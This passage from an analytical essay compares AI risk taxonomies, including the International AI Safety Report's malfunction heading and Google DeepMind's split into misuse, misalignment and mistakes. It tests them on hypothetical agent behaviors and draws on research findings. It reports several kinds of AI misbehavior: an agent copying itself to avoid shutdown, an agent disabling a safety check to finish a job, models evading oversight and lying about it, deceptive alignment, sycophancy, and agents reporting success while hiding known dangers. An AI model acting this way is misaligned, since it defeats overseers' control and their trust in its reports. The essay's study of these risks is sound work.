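The agent that copies itself to avoid shutdown (E) is a rogue AI and a clear case of power-seeking. Poor security at the company may have made the copying possible, which would add an organizational cause. Unlike *TASRA*, this scheme can distinguish the agent from one that was only pursuing its assigned task, because it lists power-seeking and proxy gaming separately under the same heading.

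## International AI Safety Report: the malfunction category

Hendrycks and colleagues separate organizational accidents from rogue AIs. The *International AI Safety Report* puts both under "risks from malfunctions", one of its three categories. The other two are malicious use and systemic risks. The malfunction category covers both a chatbot that invents a court precedent and a permanent loss of human control over an AI system.

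The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominate members of its advisory panel. The report recommends no policies but is meant to give governments a common scientific basis for making them, so its categories may affect how officials think about accidents. Three editions came out between May 2024 and February 2026, and the malfunction heading covered something different in each.

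### What moved between editions

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) divided malfunctions into product functionality issues, bias and loss of control. Product functionality issues arise when people misunderstand what an AI product can do and rely on it too heavily. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, which persuaded some lawyers to use it at work. It gave them inaccurate citations, and they faced severe professional consequences. A table from earlier research listed four ways a product can fail: the task is impossible, the engineering is faulty, something goes wrong after release, or the seller misrepresents what the product can do. Much of the trouble therefore came from advertising and users' expectations rather than the AI system itself.

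The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) replaced this subheading with "reliability issues". Users' misconceptions became one of two main causes of failure, alongside technical limitations. The 2025 edition also attributed failures to companies' incentive to release models before evaluating them properly. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues still mention that users tend to trust confident-sounding answers, but every failure they list is something an AI system does. Bengio writes in the 2025 foreword that contributors restructured the report to make it more relevant to policymakers, which explains why the material was reorganized but not why attention shifted from the product and its buyers to the system.

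The removal of bias is easier to explain. The first two editions gave it its own section, with evidence from hiring, lending and health care. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope, after consultation, to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel. They did not decide that bias had stopped being a malfunction, and their table of failures still includes biased medical information as an example of hallucination. But a hiring tool that unintentionally discriminates no longer has an obvious place in the scheme.

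| Edition | Everyday failures | Bias | Meaning of "loss of control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Product functionality issues | Own section | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when they are clearly causing harm |
| First, January 2025 | Reliability issues | Own section | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and there is no clear way to regain it |
| Second, February 2026 | Reliability challenges | No section | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |

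The interim report defined loss of control broadly, to include systems that people could not constrain for any reason, including economic pressure to hand decisions over to them. The 2025 edition distinguished between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and then stop supervising them, either because the decisions are too fast or complex to follow or because people trust the systems too much. In active loss of control, the systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. The 2025 edition concentrated on the active version, which is the subject of most discussions of loss of control.

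The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) largely removes passive loss of control from the malfunction category. It defines the term in a footnote and the glossary, and refers readers to its section on human autonomy, which is under systemic risks. This makes sense because a system that gives good advice to people who no longer check it has not malfunctioned.

Both full editions of the report discuss how someone could deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, whether from malice or from a belief that people should cede control to machines. The 2026 glossary defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intends. A system that escapes control on its user's orders is doing what the user intended, so it has not malfunctioned by this definition. The case is malicious use if the user wants to do harm, but it fits neither definition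 if the user sincerely believes that freeing the system would be good.

### Possible origins and later use

Maham and Küspert (2023) published a similar grouping in July 2023, ten months before the interim edition. Their policy brief from the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, *Governing General Purpose AI*, divides risks into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. Misuse and systemic risks correspond closely to the report's malicious use and systemic risks, and unreliability corresponds to the more ordinary malfunctions. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* summarizes Maham and Küspert's systemic risks as centralized power, societal disruption and ideological homogenization. The 2025 edition of the international report likewise put market concentration under systemic risks.

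The resemblance does not prove that Bengio's team borrowed the grouping. The summaries of the first two editions introduce the three categories without citing a source, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already discussed accidents, misuse and structure in 2019. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the first full edition, Dobbe (2025) complains that the report lists risks without considering whether its lists are complete or explaining how they were chosen.

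In its generative AI profile of July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology offered malfunction, malicious use and systemic risks as one possible way to group the risks on its list. It based this grouping partly on the report's interim edition.

The International AI Safety Report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, but *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of the academic literature, counts it as a systemic risk, along with environmental harm and structural discrimination. The disagreement may be mostly about the word "systemic". The report uses it for risks that result from widespread deployment of AI across society, and notes that the EU's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm. Loss of control would be a large-scale harm, but a single escaped system could cause it without widespread deployment.

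### Reliability and its documented failures

The 2026 edition defines reliability twice. The main text refers only to what the developer or user intends, while the glossary requires consistent performance of the intended function "under the conditions for which it was designed". An agent that fails in circumstances its designers never planned for is unreliable under the first definition but may still be reliable under the second.

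Bengio and colleagues sort documented failures into five groups. Three can affect any AI system:

- **Hallucination** is false or misleading information that the system presents as fact. Besides invented court precedents, the examples include a nonexistent discount for bereaved passengers and outdated information about events.
- **Basic reasoning failures** include mistakes in arithmetic and missed connections between cause and effect.
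- **Out-of-distribution failures** occur when a system meets unfamiliar input. An image classifier may give the wrong answer because the background lighting has changed.

The other two concern agents. In a tool use failure, an agent might expose a user's private image by sending it to an outside service. In a multi-agent failure, several agents might mismanage a shared resource because what benefits each agent harms the group.

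In most of these examples, the system lacks a fact or a skill. None involves an agent that understands an instruction and disregards it. The groups are also not based on severity, although the accompanying text mentions misdiagnoses and financial losses. In one study, AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

Agents make such failures more dangerous because a person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, while an agent may do damage before anyone can step in. Bengio and colleagues suggest this danger may matter most for agents in financial services, energy management and scientific research. When one agent divides a job among several others, an error by one can spread to the rest, and agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way. As of early 2026, there was little evidence of such group failures outside laboratories.

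The remedies are mostly improvements to models and closer supervision. Developers can train a model on difficult inputs, let it look up facts in a database, test an agent in a restricted environment, or monitor how it uses tools. These measures reduce failures, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that no combination of them ensures the reliability that critical uses require.

### Dobbe's criticism

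Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, published a response to the 2025 edition a few days after it came out. One of his main objections is that the report confuses safety with reliability. Dobbe draws on system safety, an engineering discipline associated with Nancy Leveson that has studied hazards in software-based systems for decades. In this view, an AI model can be reliable on its own, but safety is a property of the whole system of machines, people and rules in which it operates.

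Dobbe gives the example of a facial recognition system that may work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority. He also notes that weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, yet flying remains safe because fresh measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden weather changes.

The power grid agent in behavior B shows why this matters for unintended harm. The agent might manage the grid exactly as its designers wanted, given the information it has, and still burn out the line. Sending it the maintenance records would help, as would a device that limits the load on the line. A more accurate model would still lack the information that the line needed maintenance. A scheme that files accidents under "malfunctions" encourages investigators to look for a defective part even when there isn't one.

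Dobbe also objects to the word "unintended". The 2025 summary introduced malfunctions by saying that they can create serious risks even when users mean no harm. Dobbe asks whose intentions should count. Ordinary users can't be expected to spot a system's flaws, but once a type of malfunction is known, the system's developers can foresee it and should be responsible for preventing it. Otherwise, users may be blamed for faults that only the developers could have fixed.

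This is a good argument about responsibility but a weaker one about the word "malfunction". A company can foresee that a lawyer will rely on an invented precedent without intending that to happen, and people can still hold the company responsible, as with the Boeing crashes. *TASRA* distinguishes whether the creators foresaw a risk from whether they intended harm, while the malfunction heading reflects only intention. The 2025 edition also criticized developers' incentive to release products too early.

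The 2026 edition, which lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers, partly addresses both objections. Bengio and colleagues no longer introduce malfunctions by referring to users' intentions, and they name liability for harm caused by agents as a problem for policymakers. Their glossary defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, while the 2025 glossary referred to avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe's criticism may not have prompted these changes. The 2026 edition still defines reliability by what the developer or user intends, and the definition does not mention other people, such as a power company's customers.

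### Three conditions for loss of control

In 2025 Bengio named two requirements for active loss of control: AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, and they would have to use them. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added a third.

The system must have sufficient capabilities, which include deceiving people, carrying out long plans, copying itself and "oversight evasion" (getting around or disabling the mechanisms that monitor it). Experts disagree about which combination would be enough.

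The AI system must also have a propensity to use these capabilities harmfully. Someone might direct it to do so, but the more common worry is misalignment. One cause is training a system on a flawed proxy for what people want. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. Another cause is a system learning the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

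The new condition is an environment that gives the system an opportunity. Bengio and colleagues divide this condition into the importance of the processes the system deals with, the resources it can reach, and the actions it may take. An agent with access to cloud computing, for example, has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

The evidence for these conditions comes mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems still lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, partly because agents failed at long tasks. They also reported that the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their evidence predates December 2025, so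 it does not include the incidents AI companies disclosed in 2026. Agents have since become able to complete considerably longer tasks.

### Irreversible harm with oversight intact

Bengio and colleagues separate loss of control from "current instances of AI behaving in unintended or undesirable ways", which they classify under reliability. They write that loss of control would require a system to have much greater capabilities and use them in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight. This distinction assumes that the worst outcomes come from systems that resist people.

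Behavior C may not meet that assumption. Suppose the research system's new compound escapes from the laboratory and does irreversible damage. People still control the AI, even though they have lost control of the compound, because the system hid nothing and its operators can switch it off in a minute. The case would therefore fall under reliability, the same category as arithmetic mistakes and invented airline discounts. It is not malicious use, because the user wanted something harmless, and it is not systemic in the report's sense, because a single system in one laboratory caused the damage. Some of the remedies listed under reliability would be little use against it, since no database contained the fact the system needed.

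In the interim edition, Bengio pointed out that an irreversible loss of control need not be catastrophic. Computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without the internet collapsing. Being able to stop an AI system is therefore different from being able to repair the damage it causes. The 2026 section on loss of control focuses on scenarios in which people can do neither.

A harder case to classify is an AI system that makes dangerous errors but that hospitals and banks have come to depend on. People could switch it off, but doing so would be even more harmful. The system has never resisted anyone. The interim edition would probably have called this loss of control, because society could no longer constrain the system although the harm was clear. The 2026 definition might also include it, since regaining control would be extremely costly. But the 2026 boundary excludes it because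 the system has not undermined oversight. Bengio and colleagues would most likely treat it as a passive case that belongs under systemic risks. The definition and the boundary need to agree before anyone could use them to classify a real event of this kind.

### The case for one heading

The simplest reason to group reliability failures with loss of control is that no one intends the harm, except when someone deliberately induces loss of control. Vetting customers, a remedy for malicious use, therefore doesn't help with either.

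Bengio and colleagues also trace unreliability partly to developers' frequent inability to explain or predict what their models will do, and they give a similar explanation for misalignment. Some precautions, such as limiting an agent's permissions, reduce the damage it can do whether it is confused or trying to avoid shutdown. Under a joint heading, minor incidents can also serve as warnings. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and ruin them. It had no means of doing so, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse.

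The evidence for the risks in the malfunction category varies greatly. Researchers can study real cases of unreliability, such as lawyers submitting briefs with precedents invented by AI. For loss of control, they depend on experiments, theory and forecasts, and experts' views range from considering it implausible to considering it likely enough to demand attention. Describing "malfunctions" as well documented might therefore lead readers to think that loss of control is too, while describing them as speculative might lead readers to dismiss failures that are already hurting people.

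The remedies also differ when a system actively works against its supervisors. Letting a model look up facts will not help if it knows the facts and conceals them. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues discuss examining a model's internal workings, using some AI systems to oversee others, and building safeguards that work even if a model tries to defeat them.

The strongest argument for separating reliability failures from loss of control is that progress in AI can reduce one risk while increasing the other. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems generally became more reliable during 2025 and hallucinated less. Over the same period, models became better at planning and at undermining oversight in tests. A single trend for malfunctions would hide both changes. The word "malfunction" also suggests something broken, but a system that outwits its supervisors may be working extremely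 well. The malfunction heading misses this difference, which Chin captures by distinguishing between harm from failing and harm from succeeding.

The joint heading does little harm in the 2026 edition, because reliability and loss of control each have their own evidence, mitigations and challenges for policymakers. Problems arise when other documents adopt the heading without the two subheadings. For instance, a company could satisfy a rule requiring it to "assess malfunction risk" by measuring only hallucinations.

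### The five behaviors in the 2026 edition

The invented precedent (A) is the easiest of the five cases to place because it is the first example in the table of reliability failures. The overloaded power line (B) also comes under reliability, but it fits none of the five groups well. The agent did not invent anything or reason badly, and an overloaded line is not necessarily unfamiliar input. If the agent's designers had assumed that it would always receive maintenance records, it might not count as unreliable under the glossary's definition.

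The destructive compound (C) falls under reliability by elimination. It counts as a malfunction only if the user intended the compound to be safe. That seems a fair assumption about most users, though they would not usually say so in a request.

The disabled safety check (D) has features of both subheadings. Switching off a check resembles oversight evasion, one of the capabilities relevant to loss of control. The agent may also be misaligned in the report's sense, if it has a general tendency to put finishing the job above following its instructions. However, its operators can stop it and turn the check back on, so this is not loss of control as the report defines it. Both the lost file and the failed payment system are therefore reliability failures, despite the difference in scale. If many banks used the same model and their agents all disabled their checks at once, the event could also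 have fallen under systemic risks in the 2025 edition, which included single points of failure there. The 2026 edition has no section on single points of failure and mentions correlated failures under reliability.

The agent that copies itself to avoid shutdown (E) clearly relates to loss of control, but it may not meet the definition. If engineers find the copy and delete it the same afternoon, they have regained control easily, and a literal reading of the boundary would put the failed escape under reliability. Bengio and colleagues avoid this in practice by discussing a similar laboratory experiment under loss of control, as evidence of a developing capability. They treat an attempted escape as a warning, and the definition of loss of control applies only if the attempt succeeds.

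## Google DeepMind: mistakes and misalignment

The *International AI Safety Report* puts everyday failures and loss of control under one malfunction heading. Shah and colleagues separate misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, where the system does not know it is causing harm. They use "know" broadly enough to include a lending model with a bias it could never put into words. They leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper because they think mistakes are unlikely to cause the most serious harms.

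### Four areas, grouped by remedy

The paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning systems that match or outperform the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It focuses on "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity, but Shah and colleagues intend its four risk areas to apply to any harm from AI.

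- **Misuse.** A user deliberately has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment.** The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes.** The AI system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, without knowing that the outputs would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend.
- **Structural risks.** Harm comes from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems. Changing one person's behavior, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have been enough to prevent it.

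Each area calls for different work. A developer guards against hostile users by restricting access to dangerous capabilities, which Google DeepMind does through its Frontier Safety Framework. A developer guards against a misaligned system by improving the training and watching the system as a company would watch an employee it did not trust. Ordinary safety engineering should work for mistakes because they involve no adversary. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot supply alone.

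Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas are "not a categorization" because the areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, and the developer should then combine the remedies for misuse and misalignment. The scheme would have a problem only if a heading led developers to the wrong remedy.

In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger thezvi describes Google DeepMind's four areas as a taxonomy of fault: the user misbehaved, the AI misbehaved on purpose, the AI misbehaved by accident, or nobody in particular was to blame. thezvi thinks the areas nearly cover everything if read broadly, but that they leave out cases where a person makes an understandable error and asks for the wrong thing, and the AI does exactly what that person wanted. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which someone misconfigures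 a price-monitoring agent and it sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service, slowing it down for everyone else. "Mistake" is the nearest heading if the agent did not know what it was doing to the service, although the original error was human.

### What counts as knowing

The longer definition of misalignment depends on the reasons for harm instead of the system's knowledge. An AI system's behavior is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system, its training process, or both. The system need not be able to describe the factor. A factor counts as intrinsic if a probe, a simple program trained to read a model's internal activity, could detect it there. Shah and colleagues compare this to unconscious biases,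 which affect a person's behavior even if the person cannot articulate them.

A mistake can have an extrinsic reason, meaning one that lies in the AI system's surroundings. For example, a system that hasn't been told the user is at a funeral might make a joke about death that would normally be funny but hurts the user in that setting.

By this test, statistical bias and sycophancy count as misalignment, even though neither involves planning or concealment. Bias counts because if a system rejects too many loan applications from a minority group, some part of the model is changing its evaluation according to the applicant's group. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one experiment, users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it, and the model's evaluation matched their view 80% of the time. A likely cause is that the people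 who rated answers during training preferred ones that agreed with them.

Grouping bias with sycophancy and deliberate deception has a practical purpose, although calling a biased lending model "knowing" strains the word. All three are properties of the model, so an investigator can look for them by examining it. To judge whether a joke is safe, the investigator also has to know where people will hear it. Shah and colleagues base their main remedy on this difference. If human overseers knew everything the AI system "knew" when it produced an output, and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output, they could rule out misalignment but not mistakes, because when the system makes a mistake, it lacks the crucial fact too.

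The most extreme example of this kind of knowing involves an AI system that trades shares. Its training rewards profit and punishes insider trading only when someone detects it. The system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, perhaps by forgetting what it did. In the ordinary sense, it would not know it was committing fraud. Shah and colleagues still classify this as misalignment, because training selected the convenient belief. The grading prompt in *It's Just a Small Weapon* uses a much narrower test, under which genuine uncertainty is enough to excuse the assistant.

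Other writers also define misalignment more narrowly. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper, calls the third area "accidents" and describes misalignment as pursuing a goal that differs from human intentions. Its example is a system that is supposed to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken. This definition is harder to apply to a biased lending model, whose goal is hard to identify. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls a system aligned, to a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A system that tries and fails would therefore be aligned, and the paper's division of catastrophic risk into misalignment and misuse has no separate place for that system's errors.

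thezvi objects to the DeepMind definition on two grounds. The first is that a model can be misaligned before it has caused any harm. This seems right, since a model with a dangerous goal and no opportunity to act on it would otherwise count as aligned until the day it acted. The second is that people should look at what a system produces and not be tied too closely to intrinsic reasons. That is less convincing. The funeral joke and a deliberately cruel joke could consist of the same words, and a developer who saw only the words would not know whether to give the system more information or to retrain it.

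The definition is harder to apply to Shah and colleagues' own example of a present-day mistake, in which an AI system failed to recognize sarcasm and passed on, as serious advice, a suggestion to add glue to a pizza so that the cheese would stick. They attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information. Unlike the funeral joke, which involves missing information, the pizza advice involves missing capability, and the clues to the sarcasm may have been in the text the system read. If a probe could have detected the sarcasm in the model's internal activity, the reason for the bad advice would start to look intrinsic, and this standard example of a mistake might count as misalignment.

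### Agents that notice the danger and carry on

A recent experiment shows why this boundary matters. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks in which every page an agent reads is harmless and only the combination is dangerous. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C. Another records that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and has medical advice to avoid water above 38 °C.

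General-purpose models from developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned at length first. They could do the work, since they completed over 90% of matching tasks in which the same action was safe. They had also seen the evidence, opening the decisive page in at least 99.3% of runs, and they recognized the danger when asked about the same pages. One DeepSeek model noted the conflict in its reasoning in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, but still confirmed the booking and reported success without mentioning the problem. Claude and GPT models caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, although most of the tested configurations kept the rate low partly by leaving harmless work undone.

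Under the knowledge test, these failures count as misalignment because the agent had both facts and often stated the conclusion. However, Shah and colleagues give "The AI is an adversary" as the key driver of misalignment risk, and nothing in the experiment suggests hostility. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with budget limits, the facts that the agents had read on screen still had little influence on what they did. When one sentence in the user's instruction stated the danger, the general-purpose models' rates of harmful actions fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. The agents seem to be bad at acting on what they read, since an adversary would not usually stop because somebody had repeated a fact it already knew.

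*Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a somewhat different failure, in which an agent acknowledges that a request is harmful but justifies going ahead only because the user asked. One agent noted the risks and still lied on a tax form to reduce the tax owed. That looks like a wrong priority, which different training might correct, whereas the spa booking calls for better use of information. The reasons are intrinsic in both cases. Here the test of knowledge does not serve the aim of grouping harms by remedy.

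### Placing behaviors A to E

The invented court precedent (A) could be a mistake or misalignment. The example given with the short definition of misalignment is a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny, although the system knows they are wrong. A is misalignment if training rewarded the chatbot for sounding convincing and a probe could tell from its internal activity that the precedent did not exist. It is a mistake if nothing in the model distinguishes this precedent from a real one. The brief is identical in both cases, so neither the lawyer nor the judge could classify the error.

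The developer might not be able to tell whether a model knew its answer was wrong, either. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reviews what Anthropic reported about the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model faced a proof that could not be done. Signals that Anthropic's researchers associate with hope and satisfaction rose as it confidently presented a final proof, which was wrong. Peiris suggests that such signals may track the kind of situation the model is in rather than the correctness of its work. A researcher who relied on them might conclude that the model did not know it was wrong, while a different probe might find that it did. The definition depends on what a system could predict "in principle", but an investigator has only the probes that exist. Even a successful probe would not show whether the information it found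 influenced the answer.

The overloaded power line (B) is a mistake because the reason for the harm was extrinsic. If the agent had opened a page showing that the line needed maintenance, B would resemble the spa booking.

Shah and colleagues say the destructive compound (C) would also generally be a mistake. It fits the short definition a little awkwardly, since the outputs must "directly" cause harm and a design for a compound causes no harm until somebody makes the compound.

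Two versions of the paper's scheme classify the disabled safety check (D) differently. The overview diagram describes misalignment as taking actions that the system knows the developer did not intend, and mistakes as causing harm without realizing it. D is both by these descriptions, because the agent knew that it was not supposed to switch off the check but may not have realized that a payment system would fail. The test of intrinsic reasons classifies D more clearly, as misalignment. The agent put finishing the job above following an instruction, its designers would not endorse that priority, and the priority is in the model. This holds whether the result is a lost file or a failed payment system. If the agent had switched off the check because a faulty sensor reading indicated that it was broken, the reason would be extrinsic and D would be a mistake.

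The agent that copies itself to avoid shutdown (E) is misaligned if the copying leads to harm. It may also be a case of what Shah and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the risk that concerns them most. The term applies only if the agent pursues a long-term goal, knows that people do not want it, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. Someone who sees only a copied file cannot tell whether the agent meets those conditions. Evidence from inside the model can help more here than with A. Peiris describes another episode in which Claude Mythos Preview got around a permissions restriction with code that then erased itself. Internal features that researchers associate with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active.

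D and E thus come under the same heading, although only E involves power-seeking. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside, which excludes B and C. Their defenses against misalignment still cover D, and some suit it well. For example, limiting an agent's access could prevent it from switching off the check, whatever its motive.

### Slow harm and structural risk

A mistake must be a short sequence of outputs, which Shah and colleagues explain as one during which society and its institutions should stay roughly constant. The price-monitoring agent's millions of queries could count as short because they take only hours. The condition is meant to separate mistakes from structural risks, which develop slowly.

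The condition works less well for slow harm that one agent causes. For example, an agent that assigns priorities to patients at a national health service could underrate one rare disease because the records it receives leave out a symptom. The error could go unnoticed for ten years while medicine changes. That sequence would be too long to count as a mistake. It would not be misalignment, because the cause is the incomplete records. It would also not be structural in the sense of the list above, because correcting one system would have prevented the harm.

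Later in the paper, though, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes extend over enough time that people could in principle counteract them. The health service case fits this description, which does not require a group of actors. The 2010 flash crash fits only the first description, because it came from many trading programs but was over in minutes.

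thezvi raises a related gap. A person may defer to an AI system's decisions more and more until he or she has lost the ability to run his or her own life, although no single piece of advice was misuse, misalignment or a mistake. When this happens across a whole society, thezvi agrees that it is structural, but thinks the heading misses the case of one person and one AI. The second description would let it in, and the paper's examples of structural risk do include AI companions that distract individuals from real relationships.

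Agents also make it harder to tell short sequences from long ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a hallucination can turn into an incorrect tool call and then influence later steps. For example, an agent that invents an account number may base a month of payments on it. The first error is short and the harmful sequence is long, and the definition does not specify which to measure. Measuring the first error seems more useful, because a check there would help most.

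### The argument for leaving mistakes out

Shah and colleagues judge severe harm from AI mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. When developers must expect adversaries, they build defenses that can withstand a deliberate attack, and these should also withstand an error. In fields where errors are the main worry, such as industrial safety, engineers already take precautions that greatly reduce severe risks, and these should work about as well on AI errors as on human ones. Shah and colleagues add that such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, but concede that this is partly because they set a high bar for "severe".

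The Google DeepMind paper makes two exceptions. A system doing new scientific research could develop a harmful technology without realizing it, as in behavior C. Competition could also push countries to deploy AI in military applications despite the extreme stakes.

The main remedy for mistakes is to make AI systems more capable, which many people are already working on for other reasons. If a developer needs more assurance, Shah and colleagues recommend three further measures:

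- Keep AI out of situations where a few errors could be disastrous. They cite the agreement between the leaders of the United States and China that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Use a "shield", a separate system that verifies that each action is safe before the AI system carries it out. An AI system that cooled data centers worked this way, with a shield to keep conditions within safe limits.
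- Deploy in stages, from low stakes to high, and fix problems along the way, as makers of self-driving cars do.

thezvi accepts the argument for leaving mistakes out. Without an intelligent adversary, people can use their own intelligence and the AI's to correct errors like any other problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) handles mistakes less confidently in an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Harm without human malice must have a probability below 1 in 20,000, and the example allots half of that, 1 in 40,000, to mistakes and half to scheming by AI agents. It then leaves the mistakes to a separate safety case. Its example thus also sets mistakes aside, but only after giving them a limit that somebody has to meet.

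### Trusted agents and identical copies

The claim that defenses against adversaries also stop errors depends on what the defenses check. Many defenses against misuse check who is asking. They limit a dangerous model to vetted users, train it to refuse criminals, and protect its weights from thieves. The grid agent in behavior B would pass all these checks, because it is authorized to use the network, has permission to change the load on a line, and is doing what its operator asked.

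Defenses against an untrustworthy insider, which Shah and colleagues recommend for misalignment, are more useful. A hard limit on the load would stop both a saboteur and an agent that lacked information about the maintenance. But a monitor that looks for suspicious behavior might not flag the agent's command, because the command was honest and routine and the monitor might lack the same information. The first premise therefore holds for defenses that limit what any command can do, but largely fails for those that only identify bad actors.

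*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives a reason to expect more agents with trusted permissions. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents. Tools that change something outside the agent, such as by editing files or sending money, grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein attributes deleted live databases and the exposure of hundreds of thousands of patient records to agents' mistakes, and says they were possible because the agents had tools for irreversible actions. Stein otherwise follows the DeepMind areas but treats mistakes and misalignment together, which makes sense in a study of tools because withholding a tool prevents both.

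The second premise is that safety engineering works "as long as we continue to apply" these practices to AI. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an online post about artificial superintelligence, argues that people concerned with AI risk pay too little attention to failures caused by extreme incompetence. One of its examples is the OpenAI training run with a flipped reward sign, which continued overnight while the team slept. A single bad training run is weak evidence about how a power company would supervise an agent, but it shows that a leading developer could omit an elementary precaution.

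Even well-run safety engineering relies on different operators making different errors, an assumption that AI may undermine. Suppose an operator overlooks a certain warning one time in a thousand. If a hundred power companies employ people who err independently, the probability that all hundred overlook the warning on the same day is (1/1,000)<sup>100</sup>, or 1 in 10<sup>300</sup>. If all hundred use copies of one AI model and the copies receive identical information, the probability could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but the copies make their errors at the same time. Real copies would work in different circumstances, so the true probability would fall between these two figures.

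This also weakens the third premise, that severe harm is a high bar few errors could reach. Shah and colleagues write that settings where a small number of non-hostile actions could cause severe harm are rare. But if a hundred thousand copies of an agent each take one wrong action, the total is a hundred thousand wrong actions. Stein warns that a single faulty update to a widely used model could cause simultaneous failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) likewise reports a fear that AI errors could cause economic collapse through mismanaged financial infrastructure. Shah and colleagues make the military one of their two exceptions because of its high stakes and competitive pressure. Finance can have both, but they don't include it.

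A harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal self-driving car crash, cannot be severe by the paper's definition. Oddly, if AI agents brought down national payment systems every few months, the outages would stop qualifying as severe. But the rule has a sensible purpose, since society can learn from harms that recur. For these, Shah and colleagues recommend deploying a technology gradually, watching for problems and then tightening the safeguards. They reserve precaution in advance for harms that would be unacceptable even once. The argument is therefore not a reason to neglect smaller mistakes, although a reader who remembers only that mistakes were "out of scope" could easily think it is.

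Some critics objected to the paper's focus. According to AI News, Sandra Wachter of Oxford drew attention to present-day harms, especially AI systems learning from their own flawed outputs. Small mistakes could accumulate this way over years, and the rule about short sequences handles such cases badly. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that AGI is too loosely defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. Google replied, according to Fortune (2025), that its approach and remedies can apply to more than one definition. This reply is reasonable for mistakes, because an AI agent can overload a power line and burn it out whether or not the agent qualifies as AGI.

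The remedies also work better for some mistakes than for others. Greater capability helps. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, models that reasoned at length caused harm in 17.5% to 51.9% of runs, compared with 70.9% to 91.6% for models that did not. But the grid agent could not have learned about the maintenance by reasoning, and people may give a more capable agent more important work. A shield suits the grid, where engineers can specify a safe load, but does little for the new compound, because nobody knows which property to test for. Staged deployment could reveal an error that all copies share while only a few are in use, but a developer would have to repeat the stages with each update to keep that advantage.

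## MIT AI Risk Repository: separate labels for cause and harm

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database in which each risk has several labels. Some describe how the risk came about, and another describes what kind of risk it is. An invented court precedent can therefore be labeled as both misinformation and an accident, whereas a developer using Google DeepMind's scheme has to choose between mistake and misalignment.

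### Building the database

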